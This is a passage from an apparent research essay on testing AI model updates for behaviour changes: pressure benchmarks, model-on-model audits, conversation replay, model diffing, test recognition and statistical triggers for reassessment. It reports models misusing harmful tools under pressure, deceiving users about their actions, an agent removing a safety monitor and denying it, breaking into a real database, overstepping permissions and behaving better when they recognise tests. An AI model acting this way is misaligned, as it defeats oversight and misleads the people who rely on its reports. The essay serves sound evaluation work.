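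The model first gets the plain task and up to 12 turns. If it hasn't used the harmful tool, it gets a message that adds pressure and up to 12 more turns. This repeats through 12 messages of increasing severity, so a run can last 156 turns. The run ends as soon as the model uses the harmful tool, and the score is the share of runs in which that happens.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
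|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases on average. Testing them only with a questionnaire would therefore have missed most of the problem.

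The choice of test can reverse the measured change in propensity between two versions, as it did for the two Gemini models. Without pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash misused tools about ten times as often as its predecessor, but under full pressure it did so somewhat less often than its predecessor. Someone who ran only one of the two tests would have reported a clear change in one direction.

Part of the rise under pressure may come from the benchmark's scoring, which counts a single misuse anywhere in a run. The models had one round of turns without pressure but 13 rounds in a full run with it. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same independent 3.7% chance of misuse in every round, its score would reach 1 − (1 − 0.037)¹³, or 39%. Its actual score was 77.8%, so pressure clearly mattered. For o3 the same calculation gives 25%, well above its actual 10.5%, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase.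 The rounds aren't independent, however, since each continues the same conversation. A run of equal length without pressure would separate the two effects. GPT-4o provides other evidence that pressure matters, since more than 90% of its harmful calls came straight after a pressure message.

Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its score. This is only weak evidence that capability tests can't replace propensity tests, because with 12 models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 is compatible with the result.

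Simulated tools let testers safely observe a model making a dangerous choice. But testers can't tell from them whether the model could carry out the harmful act by itself, or whether it would make the same choice if it believed the consequences were real. PropensityBench also gives the model no safe way to finish its task, whereas ordinary work usually does, so the 46.9% figure doesn't predict how often models would misuse tools in an office. Even so, it isn't safe to dismiss such results as play-acting, because in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation while it broke into a real company's database.

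### One model auditing another

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to test another, so later questions can follow up on interesting answers, which isn't possible with a fixed prompt. A person writes a short instruction describing what to test. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

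Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 instructions, two auditors and three judges, which gave 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each tested model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. Reading the conversations can be as useful as the scores. Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users, and the conversations showed that it would do something nobody had asked for, then misdescribe it when questioned.

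Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders can regard the results as neutral. Petri's third version connects to Bloom, which examines a single chosen behaviour in much more depth.

Audits may not be sensitive enough to detect small changes. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a chat dataset, three of them cut down in different ways, and ran 1,500 Petri audits on each resulting model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, the original model averaged 2.82 and the four trained ones between 2.91 and 3.04. The paper suggests, without testing this, that short conversations rarely build up enough pressure to bring out differences that multiple-choice questions can detect. The multiple-choice answers may also have reflected what the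 models would say more than what they would do, and PropensityBench found a very wide gap between the two.

Results can depend heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a system that audits coding agents while they take real actions in a live environment. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 for harm and risk with this system and 13.0 with Petri. Real tools are only part of the difference, because ANCHOR also uses an auditor trained for the job. Haiku still scored only 12.9 when Petri used the same tasks and a stronger general-purpose auditor. A developer who improves the auditor between two releases therefore has to audit the old version again, because a higher score may otherwise come from the better auditor rather than from worse behaviour in the new model.

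### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method that uses real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from a released model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used these counts to forecast the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

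For the prohibited content where the older prompt sets had been right 54% of the time, replay was right 92% of the time. Across all 20 categories, including misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tools, when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay forecast the direction correctly 84% of the time. It was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly moved. But that assumption could never trigger a reassessment, and replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, which are the ones that matter for a trigger.

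The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so that any difference from its real rate had to come from the replay system. They found that the replay system was the main source of the largest errors. Running both versions through the same system should cancel some of that error, unless the system affects the two models differently.

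Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services that keep changing. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's internal coding work, Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the tools, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. They then used another model to distinguish the replayed work from the original. It mistook the replay for the original 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of these resources.

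Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method by replaying public conversations instead of recent private ones. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, replay correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Neither form reliably detects very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

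### Expert conversation and searches for untested changes

All these methods except open-ended audits and replay look for behaviour somebody has already thought of. People who talk to a model can notice a change they have no name for, as OpenAI's staff did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But an impression doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, another tester may not share it, and managers can easily disregard it when the measured results look good. It would be stronger evidence if several testers compared the versions without knowing which was which and recorded examples.

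Software can search for differences on a larger scale. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests an approach in which both versions answer 1,000 varied prompts from real users. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and software groups similar descriptions. Each group becomes a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables", which the researchers check on 500 other prompts.

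Software that compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without anyone specifying which changes to look for, found some that Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7% of answers from the stable version and 13.9% from a newer preview, and mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change is dangerous, but the software also detected harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial advice, even though it appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts.

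The method failed on a model that some of the same researchers had trained, in earlier work, to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. More suitable prompts might help, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

Comparing activations might reveal changes that don't appear in a sample of answers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a new version of a tool called a crosscoder on the activations of two models reading the same text. A crosscoder breaks activations down into features, or recurring patterns, and the new version reserves some features for each model alone. The researchers didn't specify what to look for, but the tool found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B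 and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening a feature changed the model's answers in the expected direction. In a test with artificial data, the new version found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also found more false ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison of this kind might have flagged the GPT-4o update. That may be optimistic, because the method looks for features that only one model has. The research on persona directions suggests that retraining often makes an existing character more active, so both versions of GPT-4o probably had a feature for flattery. The developer would then need to compare how active it was in each version. If a model's weights are private, only the developer or someone with special access can make such comparisons.

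### When models recognise a test

A test result is misleading if the model behaves better because it has recognised the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell them apart when asked may not think about the difference unprompted. In alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rate in replayed conversations was close to the rate in real use.

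Audits can be made more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible moves back to the auditor. These changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The UK AI Security Institute built a more realistic version of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor write several drafts of each move, revise them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continue with the most realistic one. They then showed another copy one audit and one real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit rose from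 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so both models could still usually pick out the audit.

The more lifelike audits also revealed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm that emerged gradually in routine work, though it had refused when the original audits stated the harm openly. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were both more likely than in the original audits to validate a sympathetic user who pushed back once. GPT-5.5 looked less concerning, mainly because the new scenarios no longer pushed it towards drastic acts such as emailing a regulator. The change in method therefore made one company's models look worse and another's look better, although none of the models had changed.

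Making a test more realistic doesn't always change the result. When Anthropic gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code for tests of reward hacking, the share of audits judged more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. If a model recognises a test, that is a reason to check the result under more realistic conditions, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

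### Grading models and training on the test

Most behaviour tests now use a model to grade the answers. Jin and colleagues compared their AI judge with three human experts, who agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but on a 100-point scale its scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs for resistance to harmful requests and 18.4 points higher for how usable the harmful content was. Jin and colleagues concluded that the judge could rank models but not measure absolute risk.

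A constant error does little harm to a comparison between versions. If the judge scores both versions 20 points too high, the difference between them is still correct. An error distorts the comparison when it depends on something the update changed. AI judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from their own model, so an update that only made a model wordier could appear to improve its behaviour. A developer can guard against this by having people grade a sample of each version's answers.

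Training can also raise a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself.

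Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they checked the fixes their AI agents had invented. For each kind of misbehaviour, they told an auditor to make up a new scenario rather than reuse templates from existing benchmarks, and the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation. Developers can also keep some tests away from the staff who train the model. Training on the test mostly casts doubt on scores that improve. It can't explain a score that gets worse even though the developer trained the model to improve it, as Grok 4.1's deception rate did.

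### Are propensities measured well enough for a trigger?

Critics of behaviour triggers can find much support in these results. The same pair of Gemini models looks better or worse depending on the amount of pressure, and changing the auditor can greatly change a score. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of that. If a developer can choose a test that produces the result it wants, a trigger based on that test won't constrain the developer much.

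Capability tests are open to much the same criticism, even though they are widely used. In May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They judged that the science of evaluating propensities and capabilities was not fully mature, and that current tests could not rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. They also noted that almost all developers test capabilities, but with very uneven rigour.

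Capability tests also depend on behaviour, since a model that deliberately underperforms scores low whatever it can do. Poor measurement of propensity is therefore a problem for both capability and behaviour triggers, so dropping the behaviour trigger doesn't solve it.

A measurement can be less accurate when it is used to trigger a reassessment than when it is used to justify a safety claim. A developer needs a good estimate of how rarely a model misbehaves before accepting a risk on that basis, but can order a reassessment knowing only that the new version probably behaves differently from the old one. A biased test can show this difference if the bias is the same for both versions. Replay already does this reasonably well for behaviour that is common in ordinary chat, so the claim that propensities are too hard to measure looks wrong for that kind of behaviour.

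The claim is much stronger for rare and severe behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging its developer's safety tests. Replay will usually miss such behaviour. Stress tests can provoke it, but the rates they produce don't show how often it would happen in real use. A developer who waits for a measured rise may well learn of the behaviour from an incident instead.

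## How large a change should trigger reassessment, and what should follow

Two versions of a model almost never get the same score on a behaviour test, even if they behave alike, because their answers vary by chance. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference matters and how much evidence to require.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version of an assistant misleads users in 1% of its answers, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts to send to each version:

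n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ depends on the rate of false alarms the developer will accept, and z₂ depends on the share of real changes it is willing to miss. Researchers commonly accept a 5% false alarm rate (z₁ = 1.96) and aim for 80% power (z₂ = 0.84), so the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version |
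|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The prompts have to be independent. Sending 23 prompts 100 times each also produces 2,300 answers, but they cover only 23 situations. Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because a hard prompt is then hard for both.

OpenAI's test of how well its models follow its Model Spec is much smaller than this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. A test this small would detect a rise from 1% to 2% only about 30% of the time. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with the Spec on 84% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between GPT-4o,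 at 72%, and GPT-5 Thinking, at 89%. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution overview and say that OpenAI has more detailed tests for specific problems. The test can reveal a broad shift in behaviour but can't establish that an update left any particular behaviour unchanged.

### False alarms

Developers test many behaviours at once, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that ordered a full assessment after every alarm would fully assess most updates that had changed nothing.

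The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per test for 20 behaviours. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in each behaviour then takes about 4,400 prompts per version instead of 2,300.

Repeating only the tests that raise an alarm, using fresh prompts, requires less testing. If nothing has changed, each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so both rounds raise one only 0.25% of the time. A real doubling would also have to be detected in both rounds, and at 80% power per round this happens only 64% of the time. Using about 3,000 prompts per round would bring this back to 80%. When nothing has changed, only one test in 20 needs a second round on average.

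The conventional 5% significance level may also be too strict for a first check. A false alarm at this stage means the developer has to run another automated test, while a missed change could reach millions of users.

### Showing that an update is no worse

A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. In an invented example, a developer sends 500 prompts to each version of a model. The old version misbehaves five times and the new one eight times. Chance could easily explain the gap, so the developer reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the rate of bad behaviour could have tripled, from 1% to 3%.

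A rule that requires reassessment only after a statistically significant difference therefore rewards developers for running small tests, which seldom find one. The alternative is to require the developer to show that the update is worse by no more than a set margin, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. With a margin of half a percentage point, the update in the example would fail, because the interval extends to 2.0 points. If both versions misbehave 1% of the time, the developer needs about 6,200 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing with that margin, or about 1,550 with a margin of one point. Under this rule, running too small a test makes the developer more likely to fail. The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test is similar, but the code doesn't set a numerical margin.

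### How large the margin should be

Statistics can't determine which changes matter. If a developer replayed a million conversations with each version, it could reliably detect a rise in the rate of a behaviour from 1% to 1.05%, but few safety justifications would depend on a change that small.

The margin should come from the safety justification. If that justification allows a coding assistant to make false reports in up to 5% of tasks, it still holds after a rise from 2% to 2.2%. But a limit alone would also allow a rise to 4.9% without any review, so the company also needs to look more closely at any change above a set size, such as one percentage point.

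One confirmed case of the most serious behaviour should be enough to trigger reassessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. Waiting for a statistically significant rise in such acts would make little sense. Even if a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a month would misbehave about 1,000 times a month.

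### Which version to compare with

Comparing an update with the version just before it helps the developer find the cause of a change, because only one round of training separates the two. But this comparison is poor at detecting slow drift. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of relevant conversations, and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point. Detecting the first increase, from 5% to 5.5%, takes about 31,000 prompts per version, while detecting the whole rise, from 5% to 10%, takes about 430. A developer that kept the original version as a fixed reference could therefore find the drift with a small test.

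A fixed reference version has to remain available to run, and its own behaviour may have been poor. For example, if OpenAI had used the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as its reference, it would have treated that version's level of flattery as normal.

The developer's published specification avoids this problem because it describes how the model should behave. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that specifications give developers a baseline for spotting problematic deviations. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back, in which the model's flattery conflicted with OpenAI's stated intentions for its behaviour. Signatories of the EU code must include such a specification in their Model Reports.

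A specification doesn't help with behaviour it doesn't mention. Chan notes that an earlier version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, had no principles on autonomy. An update that made Claude more willing to act without asking would not have conflicted with any principle on that subject. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers also have little independent guidance on writing these documents.

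These baselines help answer different questions, so a careful developer would use all of them. This adds only a modest amount of work, because the developer can save the older versions' answers and reuse them until the prompts change.

### When the standard itself changes

A specification can change between two versions of a model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of its detailed style guidance, leaving the model to adapt to people's preferences.

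*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. But some changes affect what would count as a deviation. OpenAI dropped the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can.

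If an update made the model less curious, that would have been a fault under the old Spec, but OpenAI could treat it as a permissible difference in style under the new one. Mowshowitz objects to part of this change, arguing that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Flattery remains a fault, since under the new Spec the model should not take a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

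The revision also blurs the line between capability and propensity. The October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed execution errors, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, as a source of risk separate from misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec combines the two as failures that originate with the model. He would prefer to keep them separate. Doing so would also help anyone using the Spec to decide on a reassessment, because a model that can't work out the right dose needs different tests from one that can but misstates it.

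A developer can separate a change in the model from a change in the standard by scoring both versions of the model against the same version of the Spec. Suppose the old model complies with the old Spec 87% of the time, and the updated model complies with the new Spec 87% of the time. If the old model scores only 83% against the new Spec, the update has improved compliance by four percentage points, which the matching 87% scores don't show. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this problem in their own results, where newer models would be expected to score somewhat higher because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones.

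A model may also fall short of the Spec for reasons other than an update. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The developer still has to check whether an update has increased the shortfall.

### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A drop in refusals could mean that the developer has fixed an overcautious model or weakened a safeguard. If a test contains equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, the overall refusal rate can't distinguish the two, because refusing fewer requests of either kind lowers it.

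| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| Update A | 98% | 4% | 51% |
| Update B | 92% | 16% | 54% |

Update A is an improvement, and it refuses less often overall. Update B is worse than the old version in both respects but has the same overall refusal rate. A trigger based on the overall rate would therefore flag only Update A.

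Testers need to know what the developer intends before they can sort requests into harmful and harmless. The EU code requires specifications to list the topics on which a model should refuse. Chan argues that they must also be detailed enough to settle cases that affect systemic risk. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons doesn't make clear whether the model may give general facts about them. Until the developer decides, nobody can say whether an update that makes the model start giving those facts has repaired or damaged it.

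### Matching the response to the change

The developer can match its response to the size of a measured change and how much depends on it, and a full assessment isn't always needed.

| What the developer finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Every difference is within its margin | Release the update and keep the results for later comparisons |
| One behaviour has changed by more than its margin | Retest it and related behaviours with fresh prompts |
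| The results are unclear, and any harm would be limited and reversible | Release to a small share of users and monitor closely |
| A serious fault appears after release | Restore the last version that passed assessment |
| The change undermines the safety justification | Repeat the full assessment before release |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, has a similar structure. The developer runs quick tests after each phase of post-training, after each doubling of effective compute, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. A material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances triggers a full assessment. However, the developer uses the quick tests to place the model in a risk tier, and the template defines those tiers by capability. A developer that copied the template would need to add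 behaviour tests, or it might miss the changes in propensity that should trigger a full assessment. METR says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group likewise tries to recommend further steps that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because many can carry over from earlier releases.

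A staged release can reveal faults that the tests missed, but only fairly common ones. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer also can't rely on users' ratings alone, since users favoured the flattering GPT-4o.

In 2026, OpenAI used several of these responses in turn during an internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks, then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll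 back a model.

### Release decisions based on behaviour in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

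This decision is the clearest evidence so far that OpenAI will act on its 2025 pledge to block launches over behaviour. It meant giving up a more capable product, and the news came the day before the company's annual developer conference. A review of dangerous abilities alone would have missed both problems.

The month before, OpenAI had responded to GPT-6 Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity by strengthening monitoring and security, and then released the model. Such safeguards can restrict what people do with a dangerous ability, but they help less when an assistant misreports its own work, because the user has to be able to rely on each report.

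Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The two decisions are consistent if the decline in GPT-6.2 was much smaller. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published the margin it uses.

OpenAI has announced other changes that would bring behaviour into earlier decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the cancellation, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposed guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring of behaviour as part of using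 a model internally.

Buyers are also starting to gain a role in reassessment. A contract clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. It combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Agencies can therefore check whether an update changes the model's behaviour in their own work, even if the developer saw no reason to reassess it. Few agencies will have thousands of suitable prompts, so these tests will mostly detect large changes.

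### A two-trigger rule applied to four updates

Under one illustrative rule, the developer runs quick tests after every round of post-training and compares the results with those of the last fully assessed version. The tests cover dangerous abilities and four behaviours: honesty, sycophancy, refusals and respect for restrictions. The capability trigger applies if any dangerous ability has risen by more than its margin. The behaviour trigger applies if the developer can't show that no behaviour has worsened by more than its margin.

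| Update | Capability result | Behaviour result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | Level | All four within their margins | Release |
| More training on code | Finds 45% of planted software flaws, up from 30% | All four within their margins | Full cybersecurity tests, and a review of the behaviour limits |
| New mix of reward signals | Level | Praises bad plans in 12% of cases, up from 5% | Hold the release, and retest sycophancy and honesty |
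| Training on long tasks | Finds 45% of planted flaws, up from 30% | Works around restrictions in 2% of tasks, up from 0.5% | Full assessment before release |

The first update still has to pass the behaviour tests, because compression could have changed how the model behaves. For the second, the developer reviews its behaviour limits because a more capable model does more damage each time it misbehaves. The third update meets only the behaviour trigger.

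If the retest confirms the third update's flattery, the developer can change the reward weights and try again, or keep the old version.

### Practical objections

Every update changes some behaviour, so a behaviour trigger could apply every time. This would be a serious problem at the current pace of releases. Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026), a tracker of AI releases, lists six new models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 22 September and 7 October 2026, with GPT-6.1 Sol released a week after GPT-6 Sol. The problem arises if any detectable difference counts as a trigger. It is much less serious if the rule names a few behaviours in advance, sets a margin for each and requires another automated test as the first step. If large changes in honesty did appear in every update, the developer would have a problem with its training, and removing the trigger would only hide that problem.

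Reviews could also delay urgent fixes. If a model is giving dangerous medical advice, delaying the corrected version for a week of tests could do more harm than releasing it at once. But the developer can often restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while it tests the new one. Some fixes also don't change the model's weights. For example, Runeval classes OpenAI's September repair of an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna as a change to its programming interface. In a real emergency with no safe earlier version, it would be reasonable to test the fault and closely related behaviours first, release the fix, and complete the other tests within a fixed number of days.

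Developers might also train their models to pass whatever tests the trigger uses. Any test with consequences carries this risk, including capability tests, but private prompts help reveal it. If an update gains ten points on a public honesty test and only two on a private one, much of the public gain probably doesn't reflect greater honesty. An outside evaluator could hold the private prompts so that the developer doesn't have access to them.

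The burden of reporting is a common concern in industry. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on the EU code filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to a proposed duty to assess every six months whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and being followed. It argues that this would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing redundant documents, and proposes that developers instead update their Model Reports when they consider it necessary because of "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

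This is an argument against reporting on a fixed schedule, and it is compatible with a trigger based on behaviour changes. A large fall in honesty could be a major shift in a model's risk profile. The work of reporting such shifts also seems manageable for a large company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary reports on misaligned behaviour, starting with six cases from the previous six months. Writing up selected cases takes less work than reporting on every update, but a trigger with sensible margins wouldn't require a report on every update either.

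However, the submission also asks the drafters to limit developers' duty to monitor released models where that duty extends to products built on them. It suggests that it would be enough for developers to investigate reports from the companies that run those products. Without regular reports or close monitoring, a developer could easily miss the shift that is supposed to prompt an update.
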